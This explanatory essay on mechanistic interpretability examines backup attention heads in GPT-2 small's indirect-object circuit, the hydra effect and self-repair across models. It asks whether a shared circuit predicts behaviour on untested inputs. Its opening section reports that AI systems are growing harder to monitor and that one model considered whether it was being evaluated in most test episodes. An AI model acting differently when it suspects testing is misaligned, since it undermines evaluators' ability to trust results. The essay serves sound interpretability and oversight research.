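# Backup heads, self-repair, and whether a shared circuit predicts consistent behavior

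## Circuits, ablation, and the argument from a shared circuit to consistent behavior

Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to explain what a neural network does by examining its internal computations. One of their main objects of study is the circuit, a subgraph of a model's components and connections that researchers believe produces a given behavior. In a language model, that behavior may be as narrow as completing a sentence with the right name. When discovery methods return the same circuit on different prompts, researchers call it a shared circuit. A shared circuit can suggest, but does not prove, that the model will also behave the same way on untested prompts.

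Two findings complicate that inference. Some attention heads, known as backup heads, contribute little on the tested prompts but take on a function when researchers disable the heads that normally perform it. More generally, when one part of a network stops working, later parts often make up for some of the loss, an effect called self-repair. A component can therefore look irrelevant in every test and still be able to produce the behavior.

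Evaluators want to infer behavior from circuits because tests cover a tiny share of the inputs a deployed model will meet, and because recent models often recognize when they are being tested. The UK government's AI Security Institute warned in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. In 96% of episodes in one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues, lists safety guarantees that must hold beyond the tested inputs among the purposes that most need mechanistic methods.

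### How a transformer arrives at its next word

The models in question are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assign each token position a vector, a long list of numbers. In each layer, components read that vector and add their output to it. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Because components only add to it, the final vector equals the starting vector plus every component's contribution at that position, and researchers can examine each contribution separately.

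Attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head computes a query vector and compares it with the key vectors at that position and all earlier ones. The more closely a key matches the query, the more attention the head gives to that key's position. The head then sums the value vectors from those positions, weighted by attention, and adds the result to the stream. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer transforms the vector at each position separately, without moving information between positions. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model often studied in circuit research, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, for a total of 144 heads.

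After the last layer, the model rescales the final vector and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix. This produces one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula converts the logits into probabilities. Researchers often measure a behavior by the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of the competing answer. Anything that raises both logits equally, such as a general expectation that a name comes next, cancels out. When the difference is zero, the two answers are equally probable, and each additional point multiplies the odds of the correct answer over the competing one by about 2.7.

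### The indirect object identification task

The field's standard example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied indirect object identification (IOI). In this task, the model reads a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary", the indirect object, rather than "John", the subject.

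Wang and colleagues generated such sentences from 15 templates, filling in random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 of them, GPT-2 small had a mean logit difference of 3.56, or odds of about 35 to 1 for the right name, and it gave the right name the higher logit in 99.3% of cases. The average probability of the right name was only 49%, because words other than the two names can also come next. The logit difference is more useful here partly because it isolates the choice between the names.

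One simple way to solve the task is to list the names in the sentence, drop any name that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Circuit researchers want to know whether GPT-2 small does something like this internally, and if so, where.

### Ablation, direct effect and total effect

To learn whether a component matters, researchers ablate it by replacing its output with something uninformative, then compare the result with the intact model. The crudest method, zero ablation, replaces the output with zeros. Wang and colleagues found its results noisy. They suggest this is because zero is an arbitrary value and later components may depend on a head's average output as a constant offset.

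Mean ablation avoids this by replacing the component's output with its average over a reference set of prompts, which removes only what varies from prompt to prompt. The choice of reference set matters because every IOI sentence repeats a name, so an average over IOI sentences would still carry the information that a name is duplicated, which the rest of the model could still use. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names, where no name repeats and there is no single right answer. They also averaged separately for each template, so that each position always had the same grammatical role.

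Resample ablation replaces a component's output with the output it produced on a single other prompt. It is a form of activation patching, which *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes as three runs. Researchers run the model on the original prompt, then on a corrupted prompt that lacks the relevant signal, and then again on one of those prompts with one component's output taken from the other run. Putting the corrupted output into the original run tests whether the component is necessary, and the reverse swap tests whether it is sufficient. Bayat Makou and colleagues note that the choice among zero, mean and resample ablation can change which circuit researchers recover, even for the same model and task.

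Ablation can also measure two different quantities, and confusing them leads to mistakes about redundancy. A component's direct effect is what it adds to the output score with all later components held fixed. Because the residual stream is a sum, researchers can estimate this effect by multiplying the component's output by the unembedding matrix and comparing the resulting scores for the correct and competing names, though the final rescaling makes this an approximation. The total effect is the change in the output score when researchers ablate the component and let all later components change in response.

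Suppose a head directly adds 2.0 points to the logit difference (the numbers here are invented). If researchers remove it and freeze everything later, the logit difference falls by 2.0. If they let the later layers respond, the fall may be larger, perhaps 3.0, because other heads relied on the missing output. Or it may be only 0.5, because later heads contribute 1.5 points more than before, in which case self-repair has made up for three quarters of the direct effect. A researcher who measured only the total effect would then conclude that the head hardly matters, although it contributed substantially to the logit difference in the intact model. The necessity test described above has the same weakness, since a component with a good substitute will not look necessary.

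Wang and colleagues separated direct from indirect influence with a technique they call path patching. They took a head's output from a three-name sentence and sent it forward only along chosen paths, such as from the head to the logits without passing through any other head. The MLP layers along the way can recompute, so their measure of direct effect is slightly looser than the definition given here.

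### The circuit in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues worked backward from the logits, looking first for the heads that directly affect the output, then for the heads that affect those heads, and so on. They found a circuit of 26 heads in seven classes. The circuit includes 1.1% of all head-position pairs, counting each head only at the token positions where it acts. Its main stages correspond closely to the simple procedure for solving the task.

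The circuit first detects that a name is repeated. At the second "John", duplicate token heads attend to the first "John" and add its position to the stream, which signals that the name has occurred before and where. Induction heads add the same signal less directly. If A was followed by B earlier in the text and A appears again, they attend to B. They depend on previous token heads, which have already marked the word after the first "John" with the information that "John" came before it.

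The next stage is S-inhibition, where S stands for the subject. Four heads at the end of the sentence attend mainly to the second "John" and pass the signal on, changing the queries of the heads that produce the answer. Those heads then attend less to "John". Wang and colleagues found that the signal has two parts, which name to avoid and which position to avoid, by using sentences that kept one part intact and inverted the other. Both parts matter, but the position matters more. When they patched the path from all four S-inhibition heads at once, the heads downstream shifted their attention from "Mary" toward the first "John".

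Those downstream heads are the three name movers, labeled 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 after their layer and their number within it. They attend to names and copy whatever they attend to into the output. With "John" suppressed, they attend mostly to "Mary", with an average attention of 0.59. To check that they copy names in general, Wang and colleagues passed names directly through the heads' weights and counted how often the same name came out among the top five tokens. This happened more than 95% of the time for each name mover, against less than 20% for an average head. The name movers are the primary heads for the last step of the task, which they perform in the intact model on the tested prompts.

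Two other heads, the negative name movers, push the output away from the names they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that this hedges against large losses when the model is wrong. The seventh class is the backup name movers, which normally do not move the name to the output but start doing so when researchers ablate the name movers.

All 26 components are attention heads. Wang and colleagues left the MLP layers running in their main experiments. In their first checks, the model could still do the task when they removed any single MLP layer other than the first, but not when they removed all the MLP layers after the first. The circuit therefore describes how information moves between words in a model whose other parts are still running.

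### Faithfulness and the limits of a diagram

The most common test of such a diagram is faithfulness. Researchers ablate everything outside the circuit and measure how closely what remains matches the whole model on the task. Wang and colleagues measure the gap |F(M) − F(C)|, where F(M) is the average logit difference of the whole model and F(C) is that of the circuit. For their circuit the gap was 0.46, or 13% of the whole model's average logit difference of 3.56, so the circuit achieves 87% of the model's performance. They also set a harder requirement, completeness, which means that the circuit and model must still match when researchers remove the same components from both.

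The 87% figure is an average over many sentences, so the circuit can still fail on individual prompts. The score also depends on how strictly researchers enforce the circuit's boundary. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared a strict test, which keeps only the connections that the discovery method selected, with a loose one, which also keeps every other outgoing connection from the components that feed them. The loose test raised apparent accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points. Faithfulness scores are therefore comparable only if the researchers ablated in the same way and at the same level of detail.

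Researchers also draw circuits for single prompts, using attribution graphs that trace how a model produced one token. The nodes are usually features, which are patterns of activity that correspond to a recognizable concept, and the connections estimate how strongly one feature influenced another. Researchers often compute the graph on a replacement model, a more interpretable approximation of the original, so the graph's accuracy also depends on how closely the two models match.

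Barez and colleagues point out that most current discovery methods identify the computation behind a specific token, and that it remains difficult to do the same for behavior that unfolds over many tokens. Much of the behavior that evaluators worry about, such as deceiving a user over a long exchange, is spread over many tokens. IOI is a much easier case, so it is a reasonable place to check whether we can infer behavior from circuits at all.

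### The inference in four premises

Stated in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. On the tested prompts, researchers find the same circuit, and that circuit reproduces the behavior.
2. The circuit contains everything in the model that can carry the behavior.
3. On an untested prompt, the same circuit will carry the behavior.
4. When the same circuit carries it, the behavior is of the same kind.

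Conclusion: the model's behavior on the untested prompt will match its behavior on the tested ones.

Premise 1 is a matter of measurement, but researchers have no settled standard for deciding whether two circuits are the same. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) found the IOI circuit again in the larger GPT-2 Medium and compared it with the circuit for a second task, giving the color of one object from a list of colored objects. Taking the 2% most important heads for each task, they found that 25 of 32 (78%) were shared, though they acknowledge that they have no exact way to quantify overlap. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five Pythia models, varying how common the copied tokens were. The circuits differed in structure but worked almost interchangeably, and the researchers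 found no reliable evidence that they performed different computations, which suggests that a structural difference between two circuits is weak evidence of different mechanisms.

Premise 2 is a much stronger claim than faithfulness can establish. A faithful circuit is sufficient for most of the behavior on the tested prompts, but the premise requires that nothing else in the model could produce the same behavior, including components that were inactive throughout the tests. Barez and colleagues describe this as a general limitation of mechanistic explanations, because researchers may find a real causal pathway and be unable to tell whether it is the only one.

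Premise 3 is a prediction that premise 2 only partly supports. If nothing outside the circuit can produce the behavior, then on a new prompt either the circuit produces it or the behavior does not occur. Researchers still need a reason to think that the new prompt will engage the circuit. Premise 3 could also hold without premise 2. A model might contain a second pathway that never becomes active on ordinary text, which would make premise 2 false, but premise 3 could still hold for every prompt that matters in practice. Premise 3 would fail if a prompt itself, without any ablation, caused a different pathway to take over the behavior.

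Premise 4 concerns what a circuit does once it is active. The same heads can produce different results on different inputs, because what they copy or suppress depends on the signals they receive. GPT-2 Medium preferred the right name in every IOI example that Merullo and colleagues tried, but it gave the right answer only 49.6% of the time on the color task. The heads that suppress the wrong name in IOI were also active on the color task, but they spread their signal over right and wrong answers alike. When the researchers adjusted four heads to act as they do in IOI, accuracy rose to 93.7%, and the later heads responded as the researchers had predicted from the IOI circuit.

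That is encouraging for anyone who hopes to apply knowledge of a circuit from one setting to another. It is also a reason for caution, because the two tasks shared most of their important heads and still had very different success rates before the intervention. The heads that differed explain much of the gap, so the result does not refute premise 4. But it does suggest that the argument is poorly supported when two tasks share only most of a circuit.

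Redundancy matters first for premises 2 and 3, because a backup head can be capable of producing the behavior without producing it on the tested prompts, and it might start to on an untested prompt.

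## Backup name-mover heads in GPT-2 small

The best-documented backup heads are in the IOI circuit. Wang and colleagues noticed that each class of head in the circuit had several members, which suggested some redundancy. To check for name movers they had missed, they ablated all three known ones (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) at once. The logit difference fell by only 5%, even though these heads write the answer into the output and ablating them should have removed most of the model's preference for the right name.

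Wang and colleagues then repeated the path patching experiment that had identified the name movers, this time with those heads ablated. Heads that had previously had only a slight positive effect were now the main contributors. Some were S-inhibition heads, which were already in the circuit. From the rest, the researchers kept the eight with an effect above 2% and called them backup name movers. Two are in layer 9 (9.0 and 9.7), four in layer 10 (10.1, 10.2, 10.6 and 10.10) and two in layer 11 (11.2 and 11.9).

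They describe this choice as arbitrary, and later work suggests that the list is incomplete. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) searched the intact model for heads that attend to the right name from the end of the sentence and copy what they attend to. The three with the largest direct contributions were the three name movers. Five others contributed only weakly. These were three of the eight known backups and two new heads, 11.1 and 11.6. When Gong and colleagues then ablated the name movers, the direct contribution of these five rose about four times as much as that of comparable heads in the same layers. Heads 11.1 and 11.6 are not among the 26 in the published circuit, so premise 2 is doubtful even for the most closely studied circuit.

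### What the backups do in the intact model

Wang and colleagues also examined what the eight heads do when the name movers are working. Four of them (9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10) behave much like name movers. In the example sentence about Mary and John, they attend mainly to "Mary" and copy it, though they contribute less. Two more, 10.2 and 11.9, attend about equally to "Mary" and the first "John" and copy both, so most of their contribution cancels out in the logit difference. Head 11.2 attends more to the first "John" and pushes the output toward "John", the wrong answer.

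The last head, 9.7, attends to the second "John". In the main text, Wang and colleagues describe it as apparently tracking and copying the subjects of clauses, but in the appendix they describe it as writing negatively, which would mean that it makes the model less likely to predict the name it attends to. They say they did not study this diversity among the heads thoroughly.

Half of the backups do something different from the name movers in the intact model, but they can still help produce the right answer once the name movers are gone. Wang and colleagues ablated everything outside the circuit, along with the three name movers, and measured a logit difference of 2.11. They then removed six of the backups one after another, and each removal lowered the logit difference, which ended at 0.81. Removing 11.2, the head that normally favors the wrong name, caused the largest drop, 0.42. The size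 of each drop depends on the order of removal, so the drops can't be used to rank the heads. Still, the result suggests that 11.2 writes something different once the heads before it stop working. That would fit a finding in *Copy Suppression* (2023) that the name movers' outputs keep backup heads from attending to the right name.

The backups do not compute the same function as the name movers, so the model's answer could depend on which heads are working. On IOI sentences, the backups lead to the same answer as the name movers, after an ablation that also changes what the backups attend to. On another prompt, their attention might not shift in the same way. If the name movers were weak and 10.2 determined the answer while still attending to both names equally, the model would have little basis for choosing between them. If 11.2 determined the answer, the model might choose "John". In both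 cases the model would still complete the sentence with a name from the text, but its choice of name could differ.

### How much the backups take over

Gong and colleagues measured in more detail how backup heads take over from the name movers. They used four samples of 96 sentences, all from a single template, and added up each group of heads' direct contributions to the logit difference before and after replacing the name movers' outputs with zeros. The second-to-last row below is the total minus the heads' contributions, and it covers the MLP layers and everything else that writes to the residual stream.

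| Source of the logit difference | Intact model | Name movers ablated | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | +2.519 | 0 | −2.519 |
| 8 backup name movers | +0.567 | +1.680 | +1.113 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.773 | +0.392 | +1.165 |
| Everything else | +0.261 | +0.218 | −0.043 |
| Total | 2.574 | 2.290 | −0.284 |

The name movers directly supplied 2.52 points of the 2.57-point logit difference. If no other component had reacted to their loss, the difference would have fallen to about 0.06, and the model would have given the two names almost equal probability. It fell only to 2.29, which lowered the odds for the right name from 13 to 1 to about 10 to 1. Self-repair therefore made up 89% of the lost direct effect.

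The eight backups supplied 1.11 points of that repair, or 44% of what the name movers had contributed. The other 133 heads supplied slightly more, at 46%. More than half of the compensation therefore comes from outside the backups, so saying simply that the backups take over is misleading.

Much of it probably comes from the two negative name movers, 10.7 and 11.10, which are among the 133 and normally work against the right name. Wang and colleagues found that both became less negative after the ablation, and that 10.7 even began to favor the right name. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) took pairs of sentences with the two names exchanged and moved the outputs of 9.6 and 9.9 step by step from their values on one sentence to their values on the other. Head 10.7 responded about seven times as strongly as any other later head they measured. Most of the backups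 responded weakly, and 10.1 and 10.6 showed no measurable response.

*ObserverBench* (Erramilli, 2026) provides indirect evidence for the same point. After confirming that ablating whole groups of heads reproduced the known backup behavior, Erramilli tried to predict the effect of ablating several name movers, backups and negative name movers at once. A model that counted the ablated heads in each group and added up their effects had an average error of 0.473 points. Adding a term for the interaction between name movers and negative name movers reduced this to 0.394. Adding the interactions that involve the backups did not improve the predictions further. Erramilli cautions that this does not prove that one pair of groups explains everything, but the result is hard to reconcile with an account in which only the backups matter.

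### Whether the model depends on the backups

A rise in the backups' direct contribution does not show that the model needs it. To test this, Gong and colleagues ablated the name movers and then froze the eight backups at the outputs they had produced in the intact model. The backups could still contribute what they normally do, but they could not react to the loss. The logit difference fell by a further 0.57, from 2.29 to 1.72. (It is a coincidence that this matches the backups' +0.57 contribution in the intact model.)

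The further loss is only about half of the 1.11 points that the backups had gained, probably because other heads compensate when the backups cannot. Freezing eight random heads caused an average loss of 0.27 points, but with a standard deviation of 0.37, so some random sets mattered too. Freezing eight heads that Gong and colleagues selected with their own search method, conditional co-ablation, caused a loss of 0.90, although only four of those heads were on the original list of backups. The known backups clearly contribute to the repair, and other heads contribute too.

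Joint ablation shows the dependence more plainly. When Gong and colleagues ablated the three name movers and eight backups together, the logit difference fell by 1.30, which is 1.9 times the 0.67 they got by ablating each head alone and adding up the losses. Within each group, the joint loss was smaller than the sum of the separate losses, at 0.28 versus 0.30 for the name movers and 0.30 versus 0.37 for the backups. Ablating either group alone removed at most 12% of the logit difference, so a researcher who looked only at the groups separately would conclude that neither matters much.

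Removing the backups therefore does more damage when the name movers are already gone. It lowers the logit difference by 1.02 points in that case (1.30 minus 0.28), more than three times the 0.30-point drop when the name movers are in place. With both groups removed, the logit difference is still 1.27, which means the model gives the right name about 3.6 times the probability of the wrong one, so other parts of the model can do much of the task without these eleven heads.

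### Why the drop was 5% in one study and 11% in the other

Wang and colleagues reported a 5% drop after ablating the name movers, whereas the fall from 2.57 to 2.29 is 11%. Both experiments ablated the same three heads in the same model, but they differed in at least three ways.

- **Baseline:** The model's average logit difference was 3.56 on Wang and colleagues' sentences and 2.57 on Gong and colleagues', so a loss of the same size makes a larger percentage in the second study. In points, the two drops are about 0.18 and 0.28. Measured against a baseline of 3.56, a drop of 0.28 would be 8%, so the baseline accounts for about half of the gap.
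- **Prompts:** Wang and colleagues used 15 templates, with the two names in either order. Gong and colleagues used one template, in which the right name always comes first.
- **Ablation:** Wang and colleagues used mean ablation, whereas Gong and colleagues used zero ablation, which also removes the constant part of a head's output.

Ahmad and colleagues argue that zero and mean ablation each disturb a head by an amount that depends on the data and that the researcher does not control, which is a general reason to expect the choice of ablation to matter. The same method can also affect two heads differently. They calculated that mean ablation pushes name mover 9.6 outside the range between its values on the two matched sentences in 40% of pairs, compared with 8% for 9.9. Neither they nor Gong and colleagues tested whether this explains the gap between 5% and 11%.

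Some of the gap may also be ordinary variation between runs. In a second experiment, Gong and colleagues again set the name movers' outputs to zero, and the logit difference fell from 2.58 to 2.36, or 9%. In every version of the experiment, removing heads with a very large direct effect caused only a small loss. That result is therefore more informative than the exact percentage.

### Telling backups from other heads

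Researchers can easily confuse backup heads with duplicate heads that are always active. If two heads do the same job, the model may still perform the task after losing either one, but the remaining head contributes the same amount as before, whereas a backup contributes more. The total effect of ablating one head cannot distinguish the two cases, so researchers need to compare the other head's direct contribution before and after the ablation.

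By this test, two of the eight backups, heads 9.0 and 9.7, look mislabeled. All heads in a layer read the same residual stream, and information flows only from earlier layers to later ones. Heads 9.0 and 9.7 are in the same layer as name movers 9.6 and 9.9 and in an earlier layer than 10.0, so ablating the name movers cannot change their outputs. Ahmad and colleagues excluded both from their measurements for this reason. If the two heads' influence on the logits grows after the ablation, the growth must come from a later component, such as the MLP layers or the final rescaling. The two heads are better described as weak contributors that are always active, which leaves at most six heads on the list that can respond to the ablation.

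The other kind is the negative name mover. Ablating the name movers also makes a negative name mover's contribution more favorable to the right answer, but mainly because the head subtracts less. Negative name movers also have a large direct effect in the intact model, so researchers can find them without ablating anything else. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) describes a method that classifies heads from their weights, without running the model on any prompts. The method identified all three name movers as copying names and both negative name movers as suppressing them.

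### Inactivity as a matter of degree

Backup heads are also partly active in the intact model, where the eight of them together contribute +0.57 to the logit difference, or 22% of the total. This is about 0.07 per head, compared with 0.84 for the average name mover. Head 10.6, a typical backup, contributes 0.07 in the intact model, where 29% of its attention already goes to the right name, and 0.21 after the name movers are removed. Whether such a head counts as part of the circuit on the tested prompts depends on the threshold researchers set.

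The backups also become more important gradually as the name movers are weakened. Gong and colleagues scaled down the name movers' outputs in steps of a quarter and measured how much ablating a single backup reduced performance at each step. The average reduction rose from 0.047 points with the name movers at full strength to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104 with them at zero.

For premise 3, this means a prompt could change which heads produce the behavior without completely suppressing the name movers. If the backups respond to a weaker signal from the name movers as they do to partial ablation, a prompt that weakened that signal would cause the backups to produce more of the behavior.

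## The hydra effect and self-repair beyond one task

*The Hydra Effect*, by McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023), gave the first evidence of something similar to GPT-2 small's backup heads at a larger scale. This matters because the backup heads could be a quirk of one small model and one kind of sentence. The new evidence came from a 7-billion-parameter model in the company's Chinchilla family, more than 50 times the size of GPT-2 small.

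McGrath and colleagues took their 1,209 prompts from Counterfact, a collection of factual statements. Each prompt names a subject and a relation and stops before the fact, as in "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", which the model should complete with "baseball". Each of the model's 32 layers has an attention layer and an MLP layer. They ablated whole attention or MLP layers instead of single heads. Their score was the logit of the model's top-ranked token minus the average logit over the vocabulary.

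### Direct effects larger than total effects

*The Hydra Effect: Emergent Self-repair in Language Model Computations* measured each layer's importance by its direct effect on the score and by its total effect, found by resample ablation. Single replacements gave noisy results, so the paper averaged over 15 of them.

For most layers and prompts, the direct effect was larger than the total effect. One would expect the total effect to be at least as large, because later layers may also rely on the missing output. The two measures were also poorly correlated, except in the late layers.

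To find out why, McGrath and colleagues recorded every layer's direct effect in the intact model, ablated one layer, and recorded the direct effects again. In one example, after they ablated attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed substantially more to the answer, while the other attention layers barely changed. They named this the hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads in place of severed ones. Many of the later MLP layers, which had been lowering the top token's score in the intact model, lowered it less after the ablation.

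### How much the later layers restore

McGrath and colleagues then ablated every layer in turn on all 1,209 prompts. For each ablation they calculated a compensatory effect. This is the sum, over all later attention and MLP layers, of each layer's direct effect after the ablation minus its direct effect before. Leaving aside the model's final rescaling step,

change in score ≈ compensatory effect − direct effect of the ablated layer.

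If a layer directly adds 1.0 point and the compensatory effect is 0.7, the score falls by 0.3.

Ablating the early layers did a lot of damage, but these layers had almost no direct effect for later layers to replace. The last layers had few layers after them that could respond. In the layers between, the compensatory effect rose and fell with the direct effect, most closely at layer 23, where the relationship explained 92% of the variance.

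That figure describes only how predictable the compensation was. How complete it was depends on the slope of the line relating the two effects, which was below 1 at every layer past layer 13. In the middle layers, where the response was strongest, later layers restored about 70% of the lost score.

The 92% is also poor evidence for backup attention heads in particular. At layer 23, almost all of the response came from MLP layers that lowered the score less than before. Attention accounted for considerably more of the response when an earlier layer was ablated. The hydra effect in the strict sense, in which a later attention layer contributes more, is therefore only part of self-repair, and its share depends on the depth of the ablated layer.

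### Single heads on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found that later layers do not restore a constant share of a loss, such as about 70%. A constant share would have let researchers correct for self-repair by scaling up their ablation results. The study ablated individual attention heads in models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama families, using text from the Pile, the large and varied dataset used to train the Pythia models, rather than factual prompts. Most of the experiments on Pythia and the two smaller GPT-2 models covered a million tokens, while those on other models, such as Llama-7B, covered fewer.

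For each token they calculated

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE,

where Δlogit is the change in the logit of the correct next token and ΔDE is the change in the head's own direct effect on that logit. They replaced the head's output with its output on unrelated text, which usually has a direct effect near zero, so ΔDE is roughly the original direct effect with its sign reversed. In their example, a head has a direct effect of 0.5, and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2. Self-repair is then −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, which is 60% of what the head contributed.

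The result can also be negative. If ablating the same head lowered the logit by 0.8, the formula would give −0.3. Rushing and Nanda call this downstream breakage rather than self-repair, because later components have made the drop in the logit larger.

Rushing and Nanda's formula measures nearly the same thing as the compensatory effect. McGrath and colleagues added up the responses of later layers, while Rushing and Nanda subtracted the head's own part from the overall change, so their measure also includes any change in the final rescaling.

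Averaged over all one million tokens, many heads in Pythia-1B showed self-repair, including some in the last layer. The repair was incomplete, so ablating these heads still changed the logit by a small but noticeable amount. Most heads have a large direct effect on only a small share of tokens, so Rushing and Nanda compared models using the 2% of tokens on which each head's direct effect was largest. Many heads in the later layers also showed self-repair on these tokens, and the amount varied widely between heads, even within one layer.

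### Variation from token to token

The most important finding for predicting behavior is that self-repair varies widely between individual tokens. Rushing and Nanda picked four heads in Pythia-410M and plotted each head's direct effect and the change in the logit when it was ablated, using 5,000 tokens per head. Two of the heads, 20.6 and 22.11, showed self-repair on average. But on individual tokens, the amount ranged from very little to more than the head had contributed, so ablating the head sometimes improved the prediction.

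For the other two heads, the researchers saw no clear relationship between the direct effect and the change in the logit. One of these heads, 20.14, had large direct effects on some tokens. Because the researchers chose the four heads by hand, the plots show how wide the variation can be, but not how common it is. The plots also show that later components do not restore a fixed share, such as 70%, for every head and token.

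Suppose a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit on each of three prompts, and after ablation later components restore 0, 0.35 and 0.7 (the numbers are invented). The average self-repair is 70%. Ablating the head lowers the logit by 0.5 on the first prompt, lowers it by 0.15 on the second and raises it by 0.2 on the third. A researcher who looked only at these total effects would call the head important on the first prompt, minor on the second and harmful on the third, although its direct contribution was the same each time.

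Averages of percentages are even less reliable. If a head directly adds 0.01 points on one token and later components change by 0.05, self-repair is 500%. A few such tokens can dominate an average. When Rushing and Nanda reported a percentage for one cause of self-repair, they limited each token's value to between 0% and 100%. This makes the average readable but hides overcorrection.

An evaluator who knows a head's average self-repair therefore knows little about what would happen on one untested prompt if that head stopped contributing. Later components might restore all of the loss or none. Premise 3 requires a prediction for each prompt, which an average doesn't provide.

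Some of the variation may come from the ablation method rather than the model. McGrath and colleagues found that the result varied substantially with the replacement output, even on a single prompt. Ahmad and colleagues dispute the conclusion that self-repair is too noisy to follow a simple rule. They argue that standard ablations disturb a head by uneven amounts. If so, the response would vary from prompt to prompt even if later components followed a fixed rule.

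To test this, they asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether factual statements were true or false. In each model, they found one or two neurons that carried just over half of the verdict signal, and weakened that signal in controlled steps. Of the 81 later components they tracked, 68 responded roughly in proportion to the amount removed. Lines fitted to the responses at three strengths explained 65% to 91% of the variance in the responses at two other strengths, depending on the model.

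This is good evidence that the average response is orderly. However, Ahmad and colleagues fitted their lines to averages over hundreds of prompts, so it is unclear how much individual prompts would still differ if researchers removed the same amount of signal from each. They also studied only one task and chose components that visibly promote or suppress words related to truth and falsehood.

Interactions between layers also vary by token without any ablation. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to cancel part of what the previous layer wrote. In text generated by Llama 3.1 8B, this happened an average of about 12.4 times per newline token and 7.6 times per "sustainability" token. These counts don't measure self-repair, since the layers aren't making up for a missing component. The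 cancellation also can't fully explain self-repair, because Patrawala and colleagues did not find it in GPT-2 models, which do repair themselves.

### Larger and newer models

In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence on model size. They tested six Pythia models on the IOI task. The models saw the same training text in the same order, which makes the comparison unusually clean. In each model they ablated heads that retrieve the right name, much as the name movers do in GPT-2 small, aiming to remove a similar direct contribution each time. They then measured how much the logit difference fell on 2,000 new prompts.

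| Pythia model | Direct contribution removed | Fall in logit difference | Share made up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 108% |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | 128% |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | −0.03 | 104% |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 46% |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 32% |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 32% |

The three smallest models had a negative fall on average, meaning they overcorrected and favored the right name slightly more after the ablation than before it. The three largest models made up for less than half of the loss.

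The share of the loss that a model recovers also seems to depend on how much researchers remove. Gupta and colleagues ablated the ten strongest retrieval heads in each model, which removed between 1.3 and 3.7 points, and the share fell from about 80% in the 410M model to about 29% in the 12B model. Model size alone doesn't determine the share either. Chinchilla 7B recovered about 70% of the loss on factual prompts after researchers ablated a middle layer, over twice the share that Pythia 6.9B recovered on IOI. Those experiments differ in task, score and unit of ablation, any of which might explain the gap.

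The larger models may still have backups even though they show less self-repair overall. In the 12B model, the remaining attention heads (leaving out two that normally suppress the answer) together added only 0.07 points after the ablation. Gupta and colleagues then froze the 34 heads that accounted for most of the helpful response at their normal outputs, and the loss rose from 0.58 to 0.88 points. In the 1B model, the corresponding set was a single head. The response in large models may be spread over many heads whose changes partly cancel out, but the researchers have not tested this. For premise 2, these results mean that a small overall repair is weak evidence that nothing outside the circuit can help produce the behavior.

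Self-repair also occurs when researchers damage heads without removing them. In the 410M model, Gupta and colleagues used a deliberately crude method to store the weights of ten retrieval heads at very low precision. The heads' direct contribution fell by 1.70 points, but the logit difference fell by only 0.54. With a better rounding method, the drop in the output was 55% of the drop in direct contribution in the 410M model and 91% in the 12B model. In a second model family, OPT, it was 41% at 125 million parameters and 98% at 6.7 billion. The tendency for larger models to make up less of a loss is therefore not specific to Pythia or to complete ablation.

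Further training can also change the amount of self-repair. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) tracked self-repair of name mover 9.9 while fine-tuning a model on IOI sentences, and found that it grew steadily at first and then shifted abruptly. This was a preliminary experiment on one head, but it suggests that a measurement made before fine-tuning may not hold afterward.

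The studies cover only models that are small by current standards: GPT-2 models, OPT models of up to 6.7 billion parameters, Pythia models of up to 12 billion, and Chinchilla, Llama, Mistral, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 models of 7 to 9 billion. None measures self-repair in a frontier model. The Pythia results suggest that frontier models might make up for only a small share of the lost effect, but these results come from one task and one training run per size, so extrapolating from 12 billion parameters to a much larger model would be a guess.

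### Functions with little repair

Some functions appear to have much weaker backups than name moving does. Rushing and Nanda report informally that previous token heads and induction heads do not seem to be self-repaired. They suggest that a model may need these functions on nearly every prompt and so have specific heads dedicated to them.

Ablations in GPT-2 small support the same conclusion. When Gong and colleagues ablated the S-inhibition heads of the IOI circuit, the logit difference fell by 1.31, about half of its normal 2.57. Ablating the circuit's induction heads lowered it by a similar 1.34, but ablating the name movers lowered it by only 0.28. The comparison needs some care because S-inhibition and induction heads work mainly by influencing later heads, and the formula for self-repair, which counts only lost direct effects, is of little use for such heads. Still, the results show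 that the rest of the model did not fully replace the missing signal.

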